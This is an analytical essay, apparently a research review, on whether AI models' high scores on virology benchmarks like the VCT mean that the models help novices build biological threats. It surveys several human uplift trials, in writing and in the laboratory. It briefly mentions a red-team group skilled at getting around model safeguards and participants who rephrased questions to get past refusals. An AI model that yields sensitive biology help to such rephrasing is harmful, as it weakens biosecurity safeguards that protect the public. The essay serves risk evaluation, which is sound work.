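The number of virologists was small. The Hindustan Times reported three dozen, and the published percentages are consistent with that. In 2025, the various models outscored 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the virologists, and each of these figures is a whole number out of 36, rounded. If there were 36, o3 outscored 34 of them and lost to two. Each virologist accounts for almost three percentage points, so the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 75% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 81% is two people.

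SecureBio recruited the 36 virologists at a conference and by email, so they weren't a random sample, and we don't know whether people who agree to take such a test are better or worse than other virologists. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of virologists that o3 would beat could be anywhere from about 81% to 99%.

The individual scores are also noisy, because each person answered only part of the test. In an extreme case, SecureBio notes that on a different test of its own, World Class Biology, the only expert GPT-5.5 did not outscore had answered just two questions. But this noise doesn't do much to explain the 94%. With short question sets, some virologists should beat o3 by luck alone, and only two did.

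The percentage also leaves out the size of each win. A model that beat 34 people by one question each would get the same 94% as one that doubled all their scores. The 94% also doesn't mean that o3 is right 94% of the time, or that it knew everything those 34 people knew. o3 missed more than half of the questions on the full test, and the virologists will have got some of those right.

Ho and Berg think that beating the experts on the VCT counts for more than beating them on other biology tests, because the questions are harder and closer to practical know-how, but they remain sceptical about inferring uplift from any test of this type. I agree on both points. None of the objections above comes close to reversing the result for individual virologists. The strict scoring and the search filter make the gap look bigger than it is, and because the virologists couldn't consult colleagues, the result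 applies only to virologists working alone.

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott treat the VCT as a reasonable proxy for "genuinely useful virological ability". They also complain that some companies set their danger thresholds so high that a virologist would fall below them, even though virologists have the skill to cause serious harm. I think the complaint is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the VCT as a proxy. Virologists who score 22% on the VCT grow and study viruses for a living, so much of their ability must come from something the test doesn't measure.

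## What must be true for a high score to imply uplift?

OpenAI's o3 did better on the VCT than almost every virologist who took it. To conclude that o3 would help an untrained person make a virus, one also has to accept five premises:

1. The test measures useful troubleshooting, the kind that gets a failed experiment to work.
2. A novice can draw that help out of the model and recognise bad advice.
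3. The novice can turn the advice into physical results.
4. A lack of such advice is what stops people now.
5. They could not get the advice elsewhere.

A person can find each premise plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of being true (an illustrative number), all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation is stricter than real cases, since a premise can be partly true, and a novice who can use only half of the advice still gains something. A false premise also doesn't prove that there is no uplift. A model might help beginners mostly by explaining basic technique, which the VCT doesn't test, so its score wouldn't reflect that help.

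### Does the VCT measure useful troubleshooting?

Whether a high score implies uplift is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers needed to test traits, such as personality, that they could not check directly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI tests fail, adds that a test's construct validity can be good in one respect and poor in another. Three respects matter here: whether the questions cover the right ground (content validity), whether the test resembles the real situation (ecological validity), and whether scores predict what happens outside the test (predictive validity).

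The VCT does best on content. Virologists based the questions on problems in their own laboratories, and Ho and Berg think the test is substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it targets practical know-how relevant to animal viruses. SecureBio deliberately left out both the most basic techniques and the most hazardous ones.

VCT does less well on resemblance to real work, because an expert has already written up the problem and listed the possible explanations. Few tests do better. Bean and colleagues found that under 10% of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The models' high scores don't seem to come from hints in VCT's list of explanations. Ho and Berg point out that models found the questions easier when they answered in their own words than when they had to pick every true statement from a list, though the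 two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because graders used a rubric for the free answers.

The weak point is predictive validity, which would require showing that models with higher VCT scores help more real experiments succeed. Researchers could test this without novices by having trained virologists bring their own failed experiments, try the model's suggestions on some and a colleague's on others, and count how many they rescue. Until someone does this, it is easier to defend the narrower reading of the score as a measure of knowledge. Reflection AI, reporting its own model's results, describes the VCT as a measure of "practical virology knowledge", which claims less than the "genuinely useful virological ability" that Hendrycks and Hiscott see in it.

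### Can a novice get the help out of the model?

The person who wrote a VCT question had already done much of the work a novice would have to do. In the baking version, the question includes the recipe, the oven temperature and a photograph of the loaf. A beginner might write only that the bread came out flat, and leave out the hot water that killed the yeast because they don't know it matters. Hong and colleagues note more generally that researchers often treat tests written by experts, in technical language, as predictors of how useful a model will be to novices.

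Bad advice is also a problem. o3 got more than half of the VCT questions wrong, and a novice would catch fewer of those mistakes than a virologist would before acting on them.

However, a real user can talk to a model for hours, ask what a word means, and put the same question to a second model. Zhang and colleagues note that testing a model with single questions could understate its help for this reason, although it could also overstate it. SecureBio also regards test scores as typically lower bounds on what a determined user could get out of a model.

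A novice may not need to recognise bad advice, because the experiment will fail and they can ask again. If a model's suggestions work 44% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries three suggestions has an 82% chance that at least one works. Both assumptions are generous. A model that gets a problem wrong once will probably get it wrong again, and one attempt in virology can take days or weeks. Still, recognising bad advice matters less when trying again takes little time or money and the cause of a failure is easy to see.

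A text-based trial can test the premise that novices can draw out what a model can do, provided the researchers also score the model alone. If novices using the model score as well as it does alone, they are getting everything from it that the test can detect. Zhang and colleagues found that novices gained a lot from models but often scored below the models working alone, so the premise seems partly true, at least for written work.

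### Can the advice become a working experiment?

The main objection is that laboratory skill is partly physical. A person can know exactly what to do and still contaminate the sample. OpenAI took this view of its early o1 models in 2024, stating that making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace" (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the published evidence).

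The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes the importance of tacit knowledge altogether. Ho and Berg take a position in between. They separate skills learned by physical practice from other know-how that is hard to write down, such as judging what probably went wrong. They observe that expert virologists regard the physical skills as important but don't treat them as the main obstacle when discussing the risks of synthetic viruses. The VCT tests some of the judgement. So someone who doubts the risk because tacit knowledge of every kind is hard to acquire should give the VCT result some weight, while someone who doubts it only because of the physical skills can reasonably give it much less.

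Only a laboratory trial can test this premise, and the largest so far found no significant gain from AI in completing its main sequence of tasks. Ho and Berg warn that a trial will overstate uplift if the tasks are too simple or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It will understate uplift if it is much shorter than a real attempt or if the participants are less motivated than an attacker would be.

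### Is missing advice what stops people?

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that high barriers to entry have kept dangerous skills rare, and that AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". The second claim follows only if lack of expertise is the barrier that matters, or one of the few that do.

The case against inferring uplift from a high score is that an attacker needs much more than knowledge. In the final version of their review, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe a chain from a malicious intention, through an idea and the biological data, to a live agent that someone has to grow, test and release. Access to information helps mostly at the early stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials. Ho and Berg quote virology experts who say that a suitable laboratory is expensive to assemble and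 hard to acquire unnoticed.

The answer differs from person to person. Most of the 30,000 presumably hold back because they don't want to hurt anyone, not because they lack advice. A complete beginner lacks advice, but also a laboratory, materials and practice, so advice alone wouldn't get them far. The premise best fits people in between, who have some training and access to a laboratory but don't know virology. Ho and Berg note a possible reply to the point about equipment, that quite a lot of people already have access to it.

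The WMDP Benchmark (Li et al.) gives three reasons to test knowledge even if equipment and materials are the real obstacle. First, automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may make that obstacle smaller. Second, some kinds of knowledge help a person get around it. Third, knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the chance of success stays low. The third reason applies least to troubleshooting tests like the VCT, which mostly cover how to make something work rather than what to make.

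*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% a year if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It is not known how much of the increase comes from troubleshooting ability.

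A second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked about laboratory results instead of test scores. Forecasters thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They therefore expected the danger to rise much less than laboratory success, as one would expect if other obstacles also stop people. These are opinions, but they may be the best evidence available on this premise, because no ethical experiment can follow people all the way to an attack. A trial that left participants to find and equip their own laboratory would cover more of the steps to an attack than Hong and colleagues did, and studies of past attempts could show where people got stuck.

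### Could they get the advice elsewhere?

The VCT partly answers this objection, because SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

But besides using a search engine, a novice without a model can watch videos of the techniques, take a course, or pay or persuade someone with training to help. Peppin and colleagues cite two earlier trials, one by RAND with 45 people and one by OpenAI with 100, in which access to a model gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone in planning an attack. Those participants used models from before 2025, and planning is a different task from troubleshooting, so the trials are weak evidence about what o3 could add.

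By 2026, another alternative was a different AI model. Anyone can download an open-weight model that beats virologists on the text part of the VCT. A developer about to release a new model could therefore argue, with some justification, that users can already get similar advice, so its model's high score is weak evidence of how much danger the release would add. The argument doesn't work for AI as a whole. If the downloadable models help novices, then AI provides uplift, and their free availability makes matters worse.

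This is the easiest of the five premises to test, because any trial with an internet-only comparison group addresses it. The researchers only have to decide whether the comparison group may use last year's models.

### Who trusts the scores, and for what

SecureBio defends tests as the second of four tiers of evidence. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, including interviews with experts and studies of past weapons programmes, which were enough to get the field started but don't persuade sceptics. Above tests of models come real-world uplift studies, and then actual attacks or near misses that involved AI. Even an attack might not prove uplift, because investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without the model. SecureBio compares tests to the laboratory stage of drug development, which is less realistic than a clinical trial in patients but far cheaper.

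SecureBio concedes that a company could suppress its model's score on a test of dangerous abilities while the abilities kept growing. It also concedes that usefulness can jump suddenly, as it did when coding agents became good enough for everyday software work, and that a steady rise in scores wouldn't give much warning. And the more closely a test matches a real threat, the less of it SecureBio can publish for others to check. But it thinks that people who dismiss these tests are demanding evidence that nobody can realistically produce for every new model, and that they rarely consider the risks of waiting.

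SecureBio values tests mainly as cheap, repeatable estimates of what a model can do, and secondarily as a way to rule out danger. Low cost and repeatability are good reasons to run tests but weaker reasons to trust a high score as evidence of uplift, since the best cheap evidence may still be poor.

In a review published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg write that a low score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Although they give the VCT more weight than other tests, they conclude that the tests as a whole don't provide strong evidence that models can help amateurs develop biological weapons.

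Ho and Berg nonetheless thought Anthropic was largely justified when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. The two conclusions are compatible, because a company can think that its model probably doesn't help amateurs build weapons and still think the chance that it does is too high to ignore. They also argue that the trials that would satisfy the most sceptical people are so expensive that requiring them before adding protections may be too strict.

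Peppin and colleagues want a higher standard of evidence. They argue that anyone who claims a model raises the risk needs both a threat model and a sound method for testing it, and that the published studies fall short on one or the other. They found that the evidence did not support the claim that current language models significantly increase biological risk. They ask researchers to analyse the whole chain from intention to release, run studies with clear controls that resemble real conditions, and pay more attention to models built specifically for biology. They also call dismissing the risk "irresponsible". Several of them work for companies that develop AI models, including Cohere and Mistral, so they have an interest in this debate, as SecureBio does.

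The review's conclusion is based mainly on trials in which people gathered information and planned, so it isn't a judgment of the VCT. The first version was written in 2024, before the VCT came out. The 2025 version mentions the VCT in one sentence, as a possible way to study troubleshooting, and notes that there were few studies of that threat.

Peppin and colleagues worry that weak tests will lead people to overreact, but Brent and McKelvey think that inadequate benchmarks, along with the assumption that tacit knowledge protects us, may create a false sense of security. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which independent experts wrote for governments, came out before the VCT and took the position that now seems most common. It found that rapid gains on tests made large-scale risks harder to rule out in future models. It also found that the real effect of AI on weapons remained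 unclear, partly because of secrecy and bans on testing.

Much of this disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on those who warn of danger. Zhang and colleagues instead say that governments and developers must either show that the models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards.

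### Ruling out and ruling in

A low score can be much more informative than a high one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models would give novices real uplift, so the chance that any one of them does is 20% before testing. If 95% of the models with uplift and 60% of those without it score high on a test, then 190 models with uplift and 480 without it get a high score. A high score therefore raises the chance of uplift from 20% to about 28% (190 in 670), while a low score reduces it to about 3% (10 in 330).

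Of the 330 models with low scores, 10 give uplift, or about 3%. A low score therefore lowers the probability of uplift from 20% to about 3%, while a high score raises it to 28%.

This happens because a model without uplift can easily score high. Each of the five premises, if false, is a way for that to happen. A model might know the answers when its users can't ask the right questions, or when they can't carry out the advice, or when they could have found it in a video. The 60% stands for how often all this occurs, and it is the number that the two sides in effect dispute:

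| Chance that a model without uplift scores high | Chance of uplift after a high score | Chance of uplift after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 11% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 30% | 44% | 2% |
| 10% | 70% | 1% |

A sceptic might choose the top row, arguing that any large model that has read the virology literature will do well whether or not it can coach a beginner. A high score would then be almost no evidence of uplift. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who treat the VCT as a reasonable proxy for useful ability, would presumably choose a row nearer the bottom. Nobody has measured the number, which would require running trials with many models and counting how many of the high scorers gave no uplift. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for their high VCT scores, so their null result on the main outcome could be a case of high scores without uplift, but too few participants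 finished for anyone to be sure.

The 95% also matters, mainly for interpreting low scores. If testers prompt their models carelessly, some models that give uplift will score low. If only 70% of the models with uplift scored high, and the 60% stayed the same, a low score would leave a 16% chance of uplift instead of 3%, which is too high to be reassuring. This is the arithmetic behind SecureBio's warning about careless testing.

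A high score also won't bring people with very different starting estimates into agreement. With the original 95% and 60%, someone who began at 5% would move to about 8%, and someone who began at 50% would move to about 61%. A second test of the same kind wouldn't help much either. If its results were fully independent of the first, two high scores would raise the original 20% estimate to about 39%. But a model that does well on one set of virology questions will usually do well on the next for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. A novice trial would add more because it tests premises that the questions can't.

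Ho and Berg's support for precautions makes sense under the same numbers. Suppose protections cost 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 10 units if the model does give uplift. Without a test, the expected benefit is 2 units (20% of 10), so the protections are worth having. A high score raises the benefit to 2.8 units, which doesn't change the decision. A low score lowers it to 0.3 units, so the company could reasonably skip the protections.

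Leading models no longer score low on these tests. If "high" means beating the typical virologist, nearly every frontier model already scored high on the VCT when SecureBio published it. Models might score low on harder tests, but only until they catch up, as GPT-5.5 already has on World Class Biology.

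## Do novices score better on these tests with a model's help?

The first trials to compare people with and without a language model, in early 2024, found no clear gain from having one. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues found a large gain. With models, novices did better on seven of eight sets of biology tasks and outscored the average virologist on the VCT.

### The trials of early 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) report RAND's test of whether a model helps a group plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers in four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus a model from summer 2023. Four biologists and four security specialists scored the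 plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

Plans from teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans from teams without one scored 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means a gap at least this big would appear about two times in three if the models made no difference. No plan scored high enough to count as satisfactory.

Twelve teams were too few to detect anything but a large effect. Judging from the published statistics, the gap between teams with and without a model would have had to be about one point to be statistically significant, and scores among the four internet-only teams varied by more than that (2.99 to 4.32). Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered much more than whether it had a model.

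Most of these teams weren't novices either, since the researchers tried to put someone with biology experience in each. They added two teams with almost no knowledge of biology or language models, and gave each a model. Those teams came last and third from last out of fifteen. But no similar team worked without a model, so their scores don't show whether the models helped. Another added team, skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored highest, and the researchers put this down mainly to careful reading of academic papers.

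One of the two models refused to answer so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but its teams lost time checking its answers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The biologists with GPT-4 got a research version that answered questions the public one would refuse. Everyone had one supervised session of up to five hours to write answers to five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Specialists graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

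GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, a trial is likely to detect a gain only if the average person with the model would outscore nearly four in five of those without it.

The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but the trial can't show that expertise was the reason, because the students had the restricted model. GPT-4 had no web browsing or other tools in this trial. People with GPT-4 wrote more complete answers, but some of this apparent gain may have come from writing style, because language models tend to write at length and people using a search engine may not write down every detail they find.

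### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic argued that a model's quiz score was not enough, and that researchers should compare people using the model with people using the internet. It ran several such trials. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a review of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes the trial reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

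People using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times that score, which Ho and Berg point out is 125%. This could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. If scores stop at 100%, a group that wrote perfect plans would score only four times as high as the internet-only group and fall below the threshold.

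Anthropic also kept the rubric private. Ho and Berg accept that some of this secrecy is probably justified, since a marking scheme for attack plans could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the range of scores. Without both the rubric and the range, an outsider can't tell whether a given multiple means that the people with Claude avoided mistakes that would have ruined the plan or that they gained points for extra detail.

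Zhang and colleagues describe the gain Anthropic measured as notable and write that it contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. They also criticise trials of this size. In a group of eight, one unusually able person can shift the average considerably.

### Eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues also objected that earlier trials tested one model at a time. They let participants use o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others, as well as Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. They added Claude Opus 4 halfway through. Most of the team worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers.

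The trial had two groups. In one, ten people, most of them from subjects such as English, film and sociology, spent two months answering questions from six tests: the VCT, HPCT, MBCT, World Class Biology, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so the trial largely compared the same people in both conditions.

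The other group was 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program. Most of them did one computer task, either with models or without. Three of the four tasks came from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark and took up to five hours each. That benchmark includes writing instructions for simulated laboratory robots. The fourth task, Long-Form Virology, was a six-part design exercise that took up to 13 hours.

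| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Dashes mark scores that Zhang and colleagues show only in charts or did not collect.

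Novices using models scored above the virologists' average on the VCT. They also did better than novices without models when the researchers gave partial credit, so the test's all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the gain.

The comparison with experts was uneven because the novices had models and could spend at least three times as long on each question. The result shows that a novice with a model can beat a virologist without one. The trial did not include virologists with models, who might have done better than either group.

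Novices with models scored below the experts on only one of the four tests with expert scores, the MBCT, which covers routine technique. The models alone scored 49.2% on it, well above the experts, so the knowledge was available, but the novices used only about half of it in their answers.

The abstract's odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. These figures pool all the tests and adjust for variability in the data, so they are lower than the raw VCT and HPCT scores for novices with models. Starting from 5%, the 95% interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) corresponds to an accuracy with models of 12% to 27%, and even the low end is more than double the accuracy without them.

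Long-Form Virology was the only test set without a gain. Participants without models scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. The researchers think models didn't help because everyone was given the key scientific paper at the start, so participants had to read a paper instead of finding one. One participant without a model wrote that having one hadn't seemed as necessary here as on tasks that involved a lot of searching.

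If that explanation is right, much of the models' help to novices on the other tests came from finding the relevant literature and putting it into plain language. A good teacher or the right paper might then give some of the same help. But the evidence is weak. Only 15 people did the exercise, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so they scored the last part on seven criteria instead of ten.

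### Models alone against novices with models

On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could use it. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full VCT, and novices who had o3 among their models scored 27.7% on a sample of 60 questions. If the sample was typical, a novice would have done much better by pasting in each question and submitting o3's answer. Novices gained 22.6 points with the models' help, compared with the 38.7 they would have gained this way.

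Most participants asked a model for the answer at some point (80.5%, by the researchers' count). But 83.1% also tried to check what the models wrote, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. A novice who checks a correct answer against a paper they can't follow may well reject the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants' choice of model may also have lowered their scores, since they sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does worse on the VCT than o3.

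This is an elicitation problem, so the trial probably understates what a practised user could get from the same models. The gap could also narrow without any new model, as people learn when to trust the ones they have. A modest gain among untrained volunteers reflects their skill as well as the model's ability.

Deferring to a model makes sense only when the model is better than its user. On the VCT, models are better than nearly everyone, but a novice who defers to one still gets the wrong answer more than half the time. The novices were bad at telling when their answers were wrong. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. In a laboratory, someone that sure of a wrong answer would probably act on it.

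Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model alone at 21.1%. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions, but the gap could also be chance. The novices worked on only 18 of these questions, and 27.8% matches five right answers out of 18. Four right answers would have given them 22%, about the same as the best model. A few participants had also found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using that test early.

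### Few people, and no placebo

All the results on the six question sets come from the same ten people. Zhang and colleagues list two people for each of the 60 VCT questions but don't specify whether that means two in total or two in each condition. The 5.1% therefore represents between three and six correct answers, and the 27.7% between about 17 and 33. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to luck, but with another ten people, the exact scores and the novices' 5.5-point lead over the experts could easily have been different.

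The largest gain in the trial came on one of the coding tasks, which fifteen people did. Participants with models scored 77.8% and those without scored 16.7%, which is consistent with seven successes out of nine and one out of six.

The ten people switched conditions in a fixed pattern, not at random. Each person therefore worked in both conditions, which is an advantage when people differ as much as these did, but the pattern protects less well against order effects. Someone who has just used a model on one virology question may carry some of what they learned into the next question, which they have to answer without the model. That would make the measured gain too small.

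Other weaknesses push the opposite way. Participants necessarily knew whether they had a model, and one working without wrote that models "would have been hugely helpful here". The ten earned $28 an hour with no bonus for right answers, and could stop once they were no longer making progress. The researchers argue that this pay gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to keep working on a question they expected to fail. Scores without models hardly changed during a task, which is consistent with participants having given up or being stuck.

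The refusals that held back the RAND teams seem to have mattered much less here. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests, because the figure comes from an AI model that read participants' notes and found no mention of trouble with safeguards in 89.6% of cases. People who got past a refusal by rephrasing the question may not have thought it worth writing down. The percentages in this part of the study also fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part, so they probably count some people once for each test they worked on.

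Participants did all the tasks on a computer, so even a clear gain doesn't show how well novices would do physical experiments. Some participants had evaluated language models before, so they were probably better at using them than most novices would be.

### Understanding or copying

A higher score with a model could mean that the novice now understands the problem, or that they copied the answer. Participants' responses were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear when they used models, and the researchers concluded that many contained model-written text. Participants' notes also suggest a good deal of copying. One person working on the HPCT felt they were "more finding answers than learning the underlying principles". Another, working on the MBCT, said they had learned a little, but nothing very complex.

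Not everyone worked like this. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed on a VCT question and read other sources to find out which was right. The researchers also estimated that people with models were more likely to catch and fix a serious mistake in their own reasoning, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, ranging from 6 to 67 percentage points.

A novice can follow instructions without knowing why each step works, and a correct answer they copied is as useful as one they worked out. Copying therefore counts as help on a single question. But on these tests an expert has already written the question, so a novice can copy from start to finish. The trial shows that novices can pass a question on to a model fairly well, with some loss, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have described the failed experiment themselves.

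Researchers could test that part by giving novices the raw notes and photographs from a failed experiment, having them write their own questions to a model, and checking whether the advice they get is as good as the advice the model gives on the expert's version of the question. They could then take the model away and ask about a similar failure to see how much the novices had learned. Neither test would require laboratory work.

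## Do novices do better in a real laboratory?

Only laboratory work can show whether a novice with a good plan ends up with a working experiment. Before 2026, the public evidence from such work came from small pilots. Romero-Severson and colleagues' study at Los Alamos had ten participants and found hints of a benefit from AI, but the effect was not statistically significant. Anthropic and AISI had also done hands-on studies. Hong and colleagues call such studies rare and note that they were very small, very short, or both.

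Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. Most of them work at Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which published a summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

### Eight weeks without a teacher

The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, 77 to a group with language models and the internet and 76 to a group with only the internet. Most were undergraduates, and 84% scored in the bottom third of the scale on a survey of biology experience. The AI group had 15 people with a bachelor's or master's degree and the internet group had 7, which probably favoured the AI group if it mattered at all. Everyone took a four-hour course on how to use language models before being assigned to a group.

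People in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and, from 7 August, GPT-5. Hong and colleagues picked these companies' models partly because they scored well on the VCT, on ProtocolQA and on a test of planning DNA assembly. The trial therefore comes close to directly testing whether high scores carry over to novices' lab work. The companies' safety classifiers, separate filters that block answers on dangerous subjects, were off, so they can't explain any lack of help.

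The five tasks were handling very small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the "core" sequence, which stands in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included many they didn't need. They had safety training, but nobody showed them how to do any of the lab work, so they had to find methods themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked.

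Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome as the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers later lowered the threshold for producing the virus to what their own staff could reach with the supplies provided, but they did so before learning who had been in which group.

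### What the novices managed

Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A one-sided test for a gain gave a p-value of 0.76.

The results for individual tasks are more mixed. The table compares the actual success rates for the core tasks with the rates the researchers estimated from pilot simulations before the trial.

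| Task | Internet only, expected | With models, expected | Internet only, actual | With models, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

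The researchers' estimate for growing cells was close for the internet group, but they were far too optimistic about DNA assembly and virus production. They also misjudged where the models would help. They expected the largest gain, 27 percentage points, on DNA assembly, which involves a lot of planning at a computer, and only five points on growing cells, which depends on careful handling. But the AI group did about 14 points better than the internet group on growing cells and slightly worse on assembling DNA.

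The gain on growing cells just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI models succeeded against 63% of those without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues compared four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck, from 5% to about 19% if the comparisons were independent. They also tested only for a gain. Testing for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled both p-values. Still, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so a real benefit on this task seems more likely than not.

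Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps, all but the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.) The steps come in order, so someone who reaches the fifth has also passed the first four. More people in the AI group started the tasks, and a group with an early lead will tend to keep it at every later step. The 21 leads are therefore closer to a handful of separate results. When the researchers modelled how far people got in each task, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

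Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimates how much AI helps on each task, using results from the other tasks as well, and accounts for differences in skill between people. The model estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of AI helping at all on such a task is about 85%. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, even though the AI group had one fewer finisher, because the model also takes account of how each person did on the other tasks.

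That ratio is the trial's most useful estimate of uplift, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that their planned one had too few successes to work with, which gave them more freedom in what to choose. It also averages over tasks with very different baselines. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so no model could have doubled the success rate on that task.

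Novices seem to gain less from models in a laboratory than on paper. The accuracies behind Zhang and colleagues' pooled result imply a ratio of about 3.4 on written tasks, which is above the top of the laboratory range. Their participants, tasks and baselines were different, so the gap between the two ratios isn't a precise measure of how much smaller the gain is in a laboratory.

### The video site

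At the end of the trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues lean towards the interpretation that novices learn laboratory technique better by watching someone than by reading instructions. But the ranking exaggerates YouTube's lead because people in the AI group had models from three companies and could split their votes among them. They also used models more than any one website. The number who chose any model over video would be more informative.

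Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs had. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difficulty of the work probably doesn't fully explain the AI group's disappointment.

### What could a trial of this size detect?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which required about 75 people per group. They recruited enough people, but far fewer finished the tasks than planned, which reduced the trial's power.

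Given the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise to about 12%. So if the models had nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. For an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%, the power was 73%. Five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, and four did.

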